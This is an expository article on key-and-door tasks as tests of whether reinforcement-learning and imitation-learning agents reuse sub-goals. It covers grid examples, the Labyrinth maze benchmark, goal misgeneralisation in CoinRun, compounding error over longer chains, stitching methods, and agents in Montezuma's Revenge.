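# Key-and-door tasks as tests of whether learned agents reuse sub-goals

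## What a key-and-door task is and what it can show

In a key-and-door task, an agent must fetch a key before it can pass a locked door and reach a goal. Machine learning researchers use these tasks, mostly in small simulated worlds, to study how artificial agents learn to carry out several steps in a fixed order. The settings range from Atari video games and grids of a few dozen squares to text puzzles for language models. Holding the key is an example of a sub-goal, an intermediate condition the agent must meet before it can meet the final one. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, describe success in these tasks as depending on reaching sub-goals in a specific sequence: first the tile with the key, then the tile with the door, then the goal.

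Much of what a key-and-door task can show comes from changing it after training. An agent that has learned to fetch keys and to open doors should cope when the key is moved or a second locked door is added after the first, while an agent that has only learned a route probably won't. Both may score perfectly in training, so researchers need to choose the change and interpret the result with some care.

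### The task on a small grid

The version below is small enough to work through by hand. S marks the start, K the key, D the locked door and G the goal. A dot is an empty square and a # is a wall.

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6
A    .  .  .  .  #  #
B    K  .  S  .  D  G
C    .  .  .  .  #  #
```

The agent moves one square at a time, left, right, up or down, and picks up the key by stepping onto it. If it walks into the door with the key, the door opens and the agent moves into the doorway. Without the key, it stays where it was. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after twenty moves.

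The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. The action is the agent's move, and the reward is a number the environment returns after it. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one episode. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns a policy by trial and error, guided by the reward. In imitation learning, it learns from recordings of another agent doing the task. The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning (BC), which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state and does not use the reward.

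Some methods build reusable steps into the agent explicitly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, defines an option as a condition for starting, a policy of its own, and a probability of stopping in each state. On the grid above, "fetch the key" could be an option. It may start in any state where the agent lacks the key, its policy moves the agent toward the key, and it stops as soon as the agent has it. A higher-level policy then chooses among options instead of single moves. The survey calls a solution modular if an agent can reuse it without regard to how it works inside, and calls solutions compositional if the agent can recombine them to solve harder problems. A key-and-door task tests for roughly these two properties, whether or not anyone built options into the agent.

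The reward usually comes only at the end. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* documents one grid-world version, in which an agent that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) and otherwise receives 0. There is no reward for taking the key or opening the door, so the agent has to find out for itself that the key matters.

### Why the order matters

At square B3 on the grid, the best move is left before the agent has the key and right afterwards. A rule that assigns one fixed move to each square cannot give both, so it cannot produce the shortest solution, which crosses B3 once in each direction. Such a rule can still solve this grid in nine moves instead of seven if the agent fetches the key along row B, returns along row A and comes down to the door. If rows A and C were walls, there would be no detour, and the agent would either never fetch the key or never leave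 with it.

The solution is to include in the state whether the agent has the key. Each square then corresponds to two states, one with the key and one without, so n squares give 2n states. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) sets up its key-based navigation task this way. Other designs include this information in the agent's observations. In the grid world of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent observes only a five-by-five patch in front of it and a signal for whether it has collected the key. Without such a signal, the agent must remember whether it has collected the key, unless it can see the full map and that the key is gone from it. If it must remember, its policy needs to use past observations as well as the current one, for instance through a recurrent neural network,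 which carries information forward from step to step.

In the task, as *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes it, the agent can open the door only while holding the key. Every successful run therefore includes getting the key before opening the door, even if the agent has not learned what the key is for.

### The moved key

Suppose every training episode uses the layout above, with the key two squares to the left of the start. An agent can solve it in seven moves by going left twice and then right five times. One agent could store this list of moves and play it back without looking at anything. Another could learn to walk to the key, wherever it lies, and then to the door. Both would make the same seven moves and earn the same reward on the training layout, so running more episodes on it would not distinguish them.

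If the key is instead at A3, directly above the start, and everything else stays the same, the key-seeking agent goes up, down, and right three times, reaching the goal in five moves. The agent with the list walks to B1, where there is no longer a key, comes back as far as B4, and spends its last two moves pushing against the locked door.

It matters that only the key has moved. A third agent might have learned to visit square B1 and then go to the door. If the experimenter moves the start to C4 instead of moving the key, the stored list fails and this third agent succeeds, even though its behaviour depends on the key no more than the list does. If the experimenter changes the walls, the start and the key all at once, any of those changes could cause a failure. Gavenski and Rodrigues's maze environment, Labyrinth, allows the narrower test because the key can change place while the walls,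 start, door and goal stay fixed.

The key's new position also matters. Besides the start and the old key square, the left-hand room has ten squares where the key could go. An agent replaying the stored list crosses two of them, B2 and B4, and picks up the key if it is on either. If an experimenter places the key at random on one of the ten squares, this agent will therefore succeed 20% of the time without taking the key's position into account. Labyrinth guards against this by placing the key on a reachable tile that is on none of the routes from start to goal.

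Stored lists of actions do pass real benchmarks. In MountainCar, a standard control problem in which a car has to build up momentum to reach its goal, Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded the actions of one expert episode and replayed them in 100 new episodes. The average reward was −104.87, which is better than the −110 at which the benchmark counts as solved.

The video game CoinRun provides a larger-scale test similar to the moved-key test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained RL agents on generated levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin at test time, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Because a running agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues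 also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible one. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a conventionally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but the baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the first figure is little evidence of even partial understanding.

These experiments also show how much a failure depends on the training data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level at test. If the key is always at B1 in training, "go to the key" and "go to B1" fit everything the agent has seen equally well, so learning the second is hardly a defect of the learning method. A fairer test varies the key's position in training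 and holds some positions back for testing.

### New arrangements, longer chains, different keys

Moving the key is one of several possible changes to the task, and an agent may handle some but fail at others. The usual terms for these changes come from research on language. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) separates five aspects of compositional behaviour in neural networks, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies them to agents that act. Zero-shot means that the agent attempts the new task without further training. Three of the five aspects correspond directly to changes in a key-and-door task.

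**Systematicity** is the ability to recombine known parts in ways that did not occur in training. The language test combines two words that appeared only in separate contexts during training. A matching test for keys and doors would use training rooms in which a key in the top row always goes with a door in the east wall, and a key in the bottom row with a door in the south wall. At test the experimenter swaps the pairings, so each position is familiar and only the combination is new. Moving a key to a square where no key has ever been tests something slightly different, because the key's position is then new too.

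**Productivity** is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training. To test it, the experimenter adds locks. In UnlockToUnlock, an existing layout that *ARM-FM* (2025) includes among its test tasks, the first door leads to a room containing the key for a second. An agent trained on single doors would have to carry out the same two steps twice. RL researchers were treating length as a separate problem by 2017. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) studied generalisation to unseen instructions and to longer lists of instructions, and proposed a different remedy for each.

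**Substitutivity** is the ability to cope when an equivalent replaces one of the parts. Kirk and colleagues give the example of stacking blocks of a new colour, since colour has no effect on how blocks behave. In a key-and-door task, an experimenter could train the agent with yellow keys and test it with blue ones. This works only if colour is irrelevant. If keys must match their doors, a blue key won't open a yellow door, so the experimenter must recolour both. The agent also needs some way to know that the blue object is a key. *Compositionality decomposed* deals with the same difficulty by including words that the network has met only in very short sentences. Similarly, an experimenter could let the agent use blue keys in a bare room before it has to use them in a maze.

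Results on these three can differ. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) point out that one agent may handle new colours but fail on longer sequences, while another with the same test accuracy does the reverse. They propose reporting an agent's generalisation boundary, which is how far conditions can move from those in training before its success drops below a set level.

### How much a longer chain should cost

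Success normally falls as chains of sub-goals get longer, even for an agent that reuses sub-goals well. If the agent completes each sub-goal with probability q, independently of the others, it completes a chain of n sub-goals with probability q^n.

| Success per sub-goal | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
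| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An agent that completes three sub-goals 86% of the time and ten sub-goals 60% of the time may therefore be equally reliable at every step, with a success rate of about 0.95 per step in both cases. If it completed ten sub-goals only 20% of the time, its average rate would be about 0.85 per step, lower than in the shorter chains. For a per-step success rate q, the chance of completing the whole task falls to a level s at a length of ln s ÷ ln q steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives this relation between step accuracy and task length on the same assumptions, and stresses how steeply the achievable length rises as q approaches 1. The chance of success drops below one half at 14 steps when q = 0.95 and at 69 steps when q = 0.99.

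Independence is a strong assumption. An agent that always succeeds in 95% of layouts and always fails in the rest will score 0.95 at any length. Recovery also raises scores, because a wrong turn on the grid above only adds two moves. But those extra moves can add up. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A fixed limit on moves will therefore penalise long chains for a reason unrelated to reuse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that evidence has not confirmed as a law, and reports that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

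The source of q's value matters even more. Experimenters often measure each skill by itself and compare the result with success on combinations. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with real robot arms in *ATOM-Bench*. They trained policies on single skills, such as pouring or picking the object of a named colour, and tested them on combinations held out of training. The best policy, Pi0.5, averaged 83.3% on the skills that the combinations required and completed 15.8% of the combinations on a single-arm robot. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to composition. However, their skill score gives credit for partly finished tasks, and it averages across skills, whereas compounding would multiply their success rates. On the same robot, Pi0.5 fully completed 46.2% of single motor tasks and 94.3% of single instruction tasks. Multiplying these rates predicts about 41% success for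 a combination of one motor skill with two instructions, and about 19% for one with two motor skills and two instructions. These estimates are rough, since the averages conceal large differences between skills, but they suggest that compounding accounts for a good part of the gap, and perhaps nearly all of it for the more demanding combinations.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that even perfect accuracy on single skills cannot rule out failure on compound tasks, because these involve decisions that single-skill practice rarely or never contains. For example, an agent trained only on one key and one door has never had to choose between two keys in view. It is therefore better to measure q inside the chain, as the share of episodes that complete each sub-goal among those that completed all the earlier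 ones. The product of these shares equals the overall success rate, even if the steps are not independent. If the shares hold steady beyond the trained length, overall success is declining because per-step failures compound. If they drop sharply at the first extra lock, the agent has probably not learned a step that it can repeat.

### What success leaves open

An agent that passes every one of these tests may still have no sub-goals. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses the task as three if-then rules. If the agent carries nothing and there is a key of the same colour as a door, it picks up the key. If it carries a key and the matching door is locked, it unlocks the door. If the door is unlocked, it heads for the goal. Each rule depends only on the present situation. An agent that follows these rules and can find its way around will deal with a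 moved key, even though it has no plan and does not represent "getting the key" as something to achieve.

Longer chains do not necessarily expose such an agent. If every door uses up its key, the same rules open any number of doors. If the agent keeps the key, the first rule never applies again, and the agent gets stuck at the second lock because it has no rule for putting keys down. That failure would look like a lack of productivity, although only that one rule is missing.

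Gavenski and Rodrigues argue that Labyrinth demands reasoning about whole trajectories, whereas solutions to older benchmarks often reduce to reactive policies. In principle, this is too strong for the fully visible version, because whenever the state contains everything relevant, some optimal policy depends on the current state alone. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) rederive this standard result in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*. Klissarov and colleagues also point out that single moves can always express an optimal policy, so perfect play never requires options. In practice, something like a sub-goal may well be easier for a network to learn than a separate reaction to every possible maze, but showing this requires evidence from inside the network. Behaviour can establish that an agent's steps carry over to new arrangements, which is a weaker claim but the one that matters for many purposes.

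### What failure leaves open

Failure is harder to interpret than success because an agent can fail a key-and-door task for several reasons unrelated to recombining steps.

The first is exploration, because an RL agent learns nothing from a reward it never encounters. On the grid above, an agent that moves at random finds the seven-move solution in its first seven moves once in 16,384 attempts. It can also succeed by a longer route within the limit, but on a bigger map with several rooms, an untrained agent may never reach the goal. Imitation learners avoid this problem because the demonstrations lead them through the door. However, a small deviation from the demonstrated path can put them in a state that no demonstration covers, where their next error is likely to be larger.

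Credit assignment means working out which earlier action led to a later reward. The agent needs the key to succeed but is rewarded only at the goal, and the longer the delay, the less reliable its estimate of how much the key helped. Memory, the ability to recall a past event when making a decision, is a separate requirement, and an agent can improve at one without improving at the other. Ni and colleagues gave RL agents a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and found that it extended memory to events 1,500 steps in the past but did not improve long-range credit assignment. They also observe that a well-known task called Key-to-Door tests both abilities at once, so a low score does not show which one the agent lacks.

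An agent may also fail to see the key because the picture has changed in a way that its visual network handles badly. *Beyond Mimicry* distinguishes such perceptual failures from compositional ones, where the agent cannot put the steps in order, and operational ones, where it cannot carry out a step. Recording which sub-goals the agent reached helps to tell these failures apart, as does starting some episodes with the agent already holding the key. If the agent then goes through the door without trouble, the fault lies in finding, recognising or valuing the key. If it still stops in front of the door, moving the key did not cause the failure.

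## Labyrinth and imitation learners

Behavioural cloning trains a policy only on recorded routes, so it is the method most likely to produce an agent that can only repeat routes. Gavenski and Rodrigues built the Labyrinth maze environment to test whether imitation learners can do more than repeat them when the maze changes.

Labyrinth stores a maze as a graph in which each tile is a node and each open passage between two tiles is an edge, so adding a wall removes an edge. The program computes a hash (a short code) for each structure and uses it to reject duplicates, so no maze occurs twice within or across the training, validation and test sets. A test maze therefore always has a new arrangement of walls, but the route through it may match one from training. This will often happen in the smallest mazes, because a 3×3 grid has only 6 routes between opposite corners that use just up and right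 moves, compared with 20 on a 4×4 grid and 70 on a 5×5 grid.

### Placing the key and the door

To make a key-and-door maze, the program generates the walls and then finds every route from start to goal. It keeps the maze only if all the routes share a tile, because otherwise the agent could walk around the door and reach the goal without a key.

The door goes on the last tile that all the routes share. Any shared tile would block the way equally well, but the last one leaves the most room for the key on the agent's side. In a maze with only one route, every tile on it is shared, so the door presumably ends up directly in front of the goal. An agent that heads for the goal will then find the door without having learned anything about doors.

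The key goes on a random reachable tile that lies on none of the routes. Gavenski and Rodrigues want possession of the key to show an intended decision, but this rule doesn't quite guarantee that, because an agent that wanders for long enough will also step on the key.

The rule also ensures that an agent with one fixed move for each tile will always fail, whereas on the small grid above it could succeed by taking a detour. A tile on none of the routes must lie in a side branch with a single way in and out, because a branch with two separate connections would itself be part of some route. The agent therefore has to cross the tile where the branch begins at least twice, turning in before it has the key and walking on afterwards.

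With a maze built this way, the experimenter can run the moved-key test described earlier, which matters most for sub-goals.

### How copying passes older benchmarks

Gavenski and Rodrigues distrust the usual benchmarks because agents can pass them by copying. In the MountainCar example described earlier, the recorded episode scored −106.45, so its replays did slightly better on average. Replay works there because the episodes hardly differ. Across 100,000 new episodes, the start state differed from the nearest one in the training data by about 0.001 per coordinate on average.

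A more flexible kind of copying was tested on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At each step, the program looked up the recorded state closest to the current one and performed the expert's action from that state. It scored 3530.24, against 3536.36 for the expert. Unlike the MountainCar replay, this program responds to what it observes, but it can only repeat recorded actions. Its near-expert score shows only that the test keeps the robot close to states the expert has already visited.

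The same lookup would probably fail Labyrinth's moved-key test. If only the key has moved, the closest training picture is likely to be the same maze with the key in its old place, so the agent will copy the walk to that tile, which is now empty.

### Results on plain mazes

Gavenski and Rodrigues tested BC and five other imitation methods. In DAgger, the expert supplies the right move in states that the learner reaches. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and uses its output as a reward. SQIL applies RL with a reward for demonstrated behaviour. BCO and IUPE receive only the demonstrator's observations and infer the actions. All six trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on the shortest routes through 100 mazes, with the start always at the lower left and the goal always at the upper right. The table gives the percentage of 5×5 mazes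 in which each method reached the goal. The last two columns come from tests that keep the walls but change either the start alone or both the start and the goal.

| Method | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes | New start | New start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37 | 6 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 | 62 | 0 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 | 68 | 0 |
| BCO | 70 | 2 | 3 | 73 | 0 |
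| SQIL | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 | 80 | 0 |

Each set has 100 mazes, and the methods solved between zero and five of the test mazes, which is too narrow a range to rank them. BC's 2% also comes from a policy that had not finished learning, since it solved barely a third of its training mazes. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained BC for 10,000 epochs, it solved all the training mazes, 41% of the validation mazes and 34% of the test mazes. With ResNet-18, a stronger image-processing network, it solved 100%, 56% and 53%. They report no such runs for the other five methods.

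They conclude that BC had learned to read the images better but still had not learned to navigate. That seems too harsh. BC solved 53% of new 5×5 mazes after training on only 100, and a policy that ignored the walls could not do that, given how many different routes there are. Some of what BC learned did carry over to new mazes, though it was unreliable.

The reward figures help explain the very low scores. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 divided by the number of tiles, and failed episodes score −4, so a failed episode on a 5×5 maze must last 1,000 moves. An agent choosing among the four moves at random would need roughly 400 to 700 moves on average for routes of 8 to 14 tiles, and would probably reach the goal within the limit in well over half of the mazes. The trained agents did far worse, most likely because they got stuck. If a policy has no memory and always takes its most probable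 move, then once it revisits a tile, it repeats the same loop until time runs out.

One wrong move can therefore ruin an episode, and success rates understate how often the agent moves correctly. The shortest possible route has eight moves. If errors were independent and always caused failure, 2% success would correspond to about 61% correct moves, 34% to about 87%, and 53% to about 92%.

The zeros in the last column need a different explanation. Every demonstration ended in the same corner, so "go to the goal" and "go to the upper right" fitted the training data equally well, as with the coin in CoinRun. The result shows that the agents didn't learn the first rule from data that gave no reason to prefer it, but it is little evidence about whether they could learn it from varied goals. The successes with new starts are not strong evidence either, because an agent placed elsewhere in a familiar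 maze may soon join a route it knows or start closer to the goal.

The results on the smaller mazes do not fit simple memorisation. An agent that had memorised its training mazes should do better on those than on new ones, but on 4×4 mazes BC solved 34% of the training set and 37% of the test set, while IUPE solved 50% and 68%. Four of the six methods scored exactly 34% in training, which may mean they had settled on much the same default route.

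None of these figures involves a key. Gavenski and Rodrigues say that their supplement covers the other settings, but its results tables are also for navigation. Gavenski's *Labyrinth 5x5 Dataset* describes shortest routes through 100 mazes per set and no key-and-door recordings. The moved-key test appears to have no published results as of December 2026. Researchers have studied imitation with keys in other environments, including BabyAI, which has recorded demonstrations, and the mazes in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, where Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from the demonstrators.

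### Measuring how far an agent generalises

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski and colleagues make the generalisation boundary mentioned earlier part of a research agenda they call Compositional Repertoire Learning, which they have not yet tested experimentally.

A terminal goal depends only on the last observation. A landmark goal requires the agent to pass through every state in a set, and an ordered landmark goal also fixes the order. In a key-and-door maze, the landmarks are the key tile, the door tile and the final tile. The locked door already enforces this order, so the landmarks don't change what counts as success and only show where a failed attempt stopped.

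The context is everything about the task that the experimenter sets deliberately, such as the walls or the number of locks. No test context must be equivalent to a training context. A distance d measures how much two contexts differ. For contexts that can be written as lists of properties, Gavenski and colleagues recommend counting the deletions and insertions that turn one list into the other. Changing "red, blue, green" into "red, yellow, green" takes one deletion and one insertion, so the distance is 2.

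If SR(d) is the agent's average success rate over all contexts at distance d, and p is the lowest acceptable rate, the generalisation boundary is

δ(p) = sup { d : SR(d) ≥ p }

The supremum, sup, is here the largest distance at which the agent still meets the threshold. A weakness of this measure is that it does not account for how the agent did at shorter distances. For example, the agent with the stored list of moves from the small grid above was trained with the key at B1, and it succeeds only if the new key is on B2 or B4. Measuring distance in squares from B1 gives the following results.

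| Distance from B1 | Possible key squares | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B2, C1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | A2, C2 | 0 |
| 3 | A3, B4, C3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | A4, C4 | 0 |

With p = 0.3, this agent's boundary is 3, although it fails everywhere at distance 2. An agent that found the key on every square up to distance 3 and on none beyond would have the same boundary. It would be safer to report the largest distance up to which success never drops below p, which is 1 for the stored list, or to publish the whole curve. Even 1 overstates the agent's ability, because its only success at that distance comes from a square on its old route.

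The choice of distance matters as much as the formula. If a context is a list with one entry for the key's square, every moved key is at distance 2, whether it moved one square or ten. With many training contexts, the experimenter must also choose which one to measure from. The nearest is the natural choice, but the definition does not specify it. Changes at the same distance can also differ in difficulty, since removing one wall may open a short cut while adding one may double the length of the route.

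### Goals never demonstrated from this start

A common way to make imitation more flexible is goal-conditioned BC, in which the policy receives a goal along with the current state. Each training example consists of a state from a recording, the action that followed it, and a later state from the same recording, which serves as the goal. The policy learns that this action is a good one for getting from the first state to the later one.

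This procedure can leave out combinations of state and target that the policy needs. Suppose half of the recordings on the small grid go from the start to the key and end there, and the other half begin on the key square with the key in hand and end at the goal. Together they contain every step of the task, but no recording runs from the start to the goal. The training data therefore has no example of an agent at B3 without the key whose target is the goal square. The most similar example is an agent at B3 with the key, moving right. If the policy follows that example, the agent walks to the locked door without the key.

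Researchers call the missing ability stitching. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) shows that more data of the same kind does not supply it. In the paper's example, one demonstrator goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and another goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. A path from 2 to 4 exists through 3, but no single recording contains both 2 and 4, even with infinitely many recordings. RL methods based on dynamic programming can find the path because they pass the value of a goal backwards, from 4 to 3 and then from 3 to 2, regardless of which recording each step came from.

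A policy may still succeed on such a pair by luck. When Ghugare and colleagues trained a Transformer-based policy ten times on a similar five-state problem, only three runs solved the unseen pair. The three successful networks learned to ignore the goal in the start state, which happened to give the right move. The other seven ignored the state whenever the goal was the test goal. After Ghugare and colleagues changed the data so that the first shortcut no longer worked, all ten runs failed. On a longer problem, the same kind of change reduced the successes from ten out of ten to none.

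They also found that most test pairs in D4RL, a standard collection of maze recordings that researchers had used to test stitching, already occurred in its training data. Good scores therefore did not require stitching. For their own experiments, they collected new recordings in which each demonstrator stayed in one region of the maze.

### Three remedies

Ghugare and colleagues address this by altering the training examples. They group similar states together. For some examples, they pick a state from the same group as the original goal, which may belong to another recording, and replace the goal with one from later in that state's recording. An action that led toward a point where two recordings meet thus becomes an example of how to reach places beyond it. This improved success on five of six maze tasks for each of the two policy types they tested, and the largest improvement in any of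 their experiments was a factor of 2.5. Ten times more data without the change helped little, and extra network layers made no difference.

One of their tasks has keys but no doors. Each demonstrator collects one of two keys, and at test time the agent must collect both and return to the start. The altered examples helped the simpler of the two policy types on all four image-based tasks, including this one.

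Locked doors would make grouping states riskier. An agent at B4 with the key and an agent at B4 without it look nearly the same, but only the one with the key can go through the door. If a recording shows an agent moving from B3 to B4 without the key, the method could join it to a recording in which the agent continues from B4 to the goal, and so teach the policy to walk to the door without the key. The method must therefore group states separately according to whether the agent holds the key.

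*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the network represents states. As the network learns to copy actions, it also learns to predict its own representations of states at varying distances in the future. States that tend to follow one another should then get similar representations, so a distant goal should resemble a nearer place on the way to it. The policy was trained on recordings that covered at most four maze cells and tested on longer journeys, in tasks without keys. In a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, success rose from 3% to 19%. Averaged over eight tasks, it rose from 26% to 35%. In a still larger maze, neither this method nor any of those it was compared with reached the most distant goals.

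Jacobson and Xue (2026), in *Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping*, test the third remedy on a proper key-and-door task, a 3D maze with keys, locked doors, diamonds and a barrel. Their method, ZALT, looks for places where recordings meet or separate, which they call hubs. It trains small policies by BC to get from one hub to the next, and a separate model to predict which hub can follow a given history of hubs. For a new task, it searches for a chain of hubs from start to goal and judges each chain mainly by its least likely link.

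The history is included because two agents may walk down the same hallway to the same door with different keys, so the hallway alone does not determine whether the door will open. Listing the hubs visited serves the same purpose as adding "has the key" to the state.

ZALT succeeded 55% of the time on pairs of start and goal that never occurred together in the recordings. The best of the methods that Jacobson and Xue compared it with succeeded 6% of the time, and the rest never did. On pairs that did occur in training, ZALT reached 72.2% and the best alternative 11%, so ZALT's advantage is mostly that it can complete long tasks at all. Its successful plans replaced some 244 to 281 single moves with about 33 steps between hubs. If every task took 33 steps and errors were independent, each step would succeed about 99.0% of the time on familiar pairs and about 98.2% on new ones, so an unfamiliar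 pair would make each step only slightly less reliable.

This is good evidence that an imitation learner can recombine its steps when its designers build the recombination in, but it concerns new journeys through a single environment. If someone moved a key to a place that no recording visits, ZALT would have no hub there and no policy for reaching it.

### Missing skills or missing direction

When an imitation learner fails on a new combination of skills, it may lack the individual skills, or it may have them and use the wrong one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, designed an experiment to distinguish these cases. A simulated robot arm has to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. They first trained a policy on four of the tasks, chosen so that each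 object, container and button appeared once. It did well on those four but succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts at the other 60.

After one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, the policy's success on the 60 rose to 54.7%. This is not a zero-shot result, since the policy had by then seen every task once. A policy trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. The first policy must therefore have already had usable skills and mainly lacked the link between an unfamiliar instruction and the right skill. If BC fails in Labyrinth when the key moves, the same check, with one demonstration per new key position, would show how much of the skill it already had.

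Wang and colleagues also asked how many combinations the training data must contain. Sixteen of the 64 tasks can include every pair of object and container, object and button, and container and button exactly once. A policy trained on these 16 succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48, compared with 78.6% overall for a policy trained on all 64. This suggests that key-and-door experiments could also use a small set of training layouts. If key position, door position and key colour can each take four values, 16 layouts cover every pair of values and leave 48 new combinations for testing.

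Their theory explains less than the experiment does. It limits the gap between training loss and test loss to

M × (marginal shift + compositional shift + context–action shift)

where M is the largest possible loss. The marginal shift measures how far the frequency of each single instruction, such as each object, differs between training and test. The compositional shift does the same for the instructions that accompany it, and the context–action shift for the situations and actions that a full instruction leads to. But the gap can never exceed M in any case, and the compositional shift alone comes to 1.875 for the four training tasks and 1.5 for the 16 when the test covers all 64. The bound therefore permits complete failure in both cases, and gives no reason to expect the good result with 16.

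The last experiment tests steps that depend on each other. The robot must put two objects into different containers, and the instruction names the second container but not the first. When placing the first object, a policy given only the current step's instruction has no information about which container to avoid, however much data it is trained on. A policy given the whole instruction can learn to avoid the second container, and it put both objects in the same container much less often once its training data included every pairing of first object and second container.

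Keys that fit only certain doors create the same dependence. If two keys are in view and the locked door is red, "fetch a key" is not a sufficient sub-goal, because the right key depends on a door the agent reaches only later. An agent built from separate skills needs a planner that passes the door's color to the key-fetching skill, so that the sub-goal becomes "fetch the red key".

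## Montezuma's Revenge and memorised routes

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer moves through rooms, collecting keys and treasure while avoiding enemies. It was long one of the hardest games for RL agents, but by 2019 the best agents had passed the human record. The game starts in the same state every time, and unless experimenters add randomness, the same actions always have the same result. An agent can therefore score highly by learning one long route.

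### The first room

The first room is a key-and-door task. It has locked doors in the two top corners. To get the key, the explorer must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, climb up a third ladder and jump to the key. It then has to go back the way it came to reach a door. Taking the key earns 100 points and opening a door earns 300. The whole sequence takes more than 200 moves, according to *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018).

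In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that moves at random earns nothing until it happens to get down two ladders and a rope, past a skull and up a third ladder to the key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of reaching the key as the product of the chances of passing each of these five stages. If each chance were one in ten, the product would be one in 100,000. In practice, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

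An RL agent that begins with random moves has almost nothing to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge. Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action from the screen image, scored 0. The best similar system at the time, Gorila, averaged 4.16 points, or at most one key in about 24 games.

### Agents with sub-goals

One way around this is to reward the agent for reaching places on the way. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built h-DQN, an agent with two networks. The upper network picks an object on the screen, such as a ladder or the key, as the current sub-goal. The lower network chooses the moves and receives a reward when the explorer reaches that object, so it can start learning long before the game awards any points.

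h-DQN's lower network first trained on randomly chosen objects for about 2.3 million steps, and then both networks trained together for another 2 million. By the end, h-DQN earned around 400 points per episode, which means it usually fetched the key and opened a door.

h-DQN learned which objects to visit and how to reach them, but Kulkarni and colleagues supplied the idea that objects make good sub-goals, along with an object detector built for the purpose. The lower network sees its sub-goal as a mark on the screen at the object's position. In principle, an experimenter could move the key and the mark together and see whether the explorer follows. But h-DQN trained and played in a single room where the key never moved, so the mark only had to tell the network which of a few fixed destinations to head for.

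Le and colleagues gave their agent more help by having an expert name the right sub-goal at each stage. The agent learned by RL how to reach each one. The first room had four sub-goals: the foot of the right-hand ladder, the key, the same ladder again, and the door. The agent had only one life per episode, so it could not avoid the walk back by taking the key, dying and reappearing at the start.

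This agent learned the first three sub-goals quickly but had more trouble with the door, and its results varied widely between runs. Under the same conditions, h-DQN largely failed to reach even the key, which was much worse than Kulkarni and colleagues had reported. Le and colleagues attribute this to h-DQN choosing bad sub-goals early on, which fills its memory with experience from irrelevant parts of the room.

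The four sub-goals never change, so the expert needs to supply their order only once, and the upper level of the agent only has to learn a list of four items. Le and colleagues' Montezuma's Revenge experiment also keeps the same layout. They ran a harder test in a maze of 16 rooms, which had no keys but had a new layout in every episode. An agent that imitated an expert at both levels reached nearly 100% success on new layouts in fewer than 1,000 episodes.

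### Agents that restart and replay

Other researchers got much higher scores by saving the game and restarting it from any point they chose. Salimans and Chen recorded one game in which they scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They then trained an RL agent, at first starting each episode near the end of the recording. Once at least a fifth of the agent's attempts matched the recording's score from that point, they moved the start a little earlier. To learn the route to the first key, for example, the agent starts right in front of the key, then partway up the ladder, then on the near side of the skull, and so on back to the beginning.

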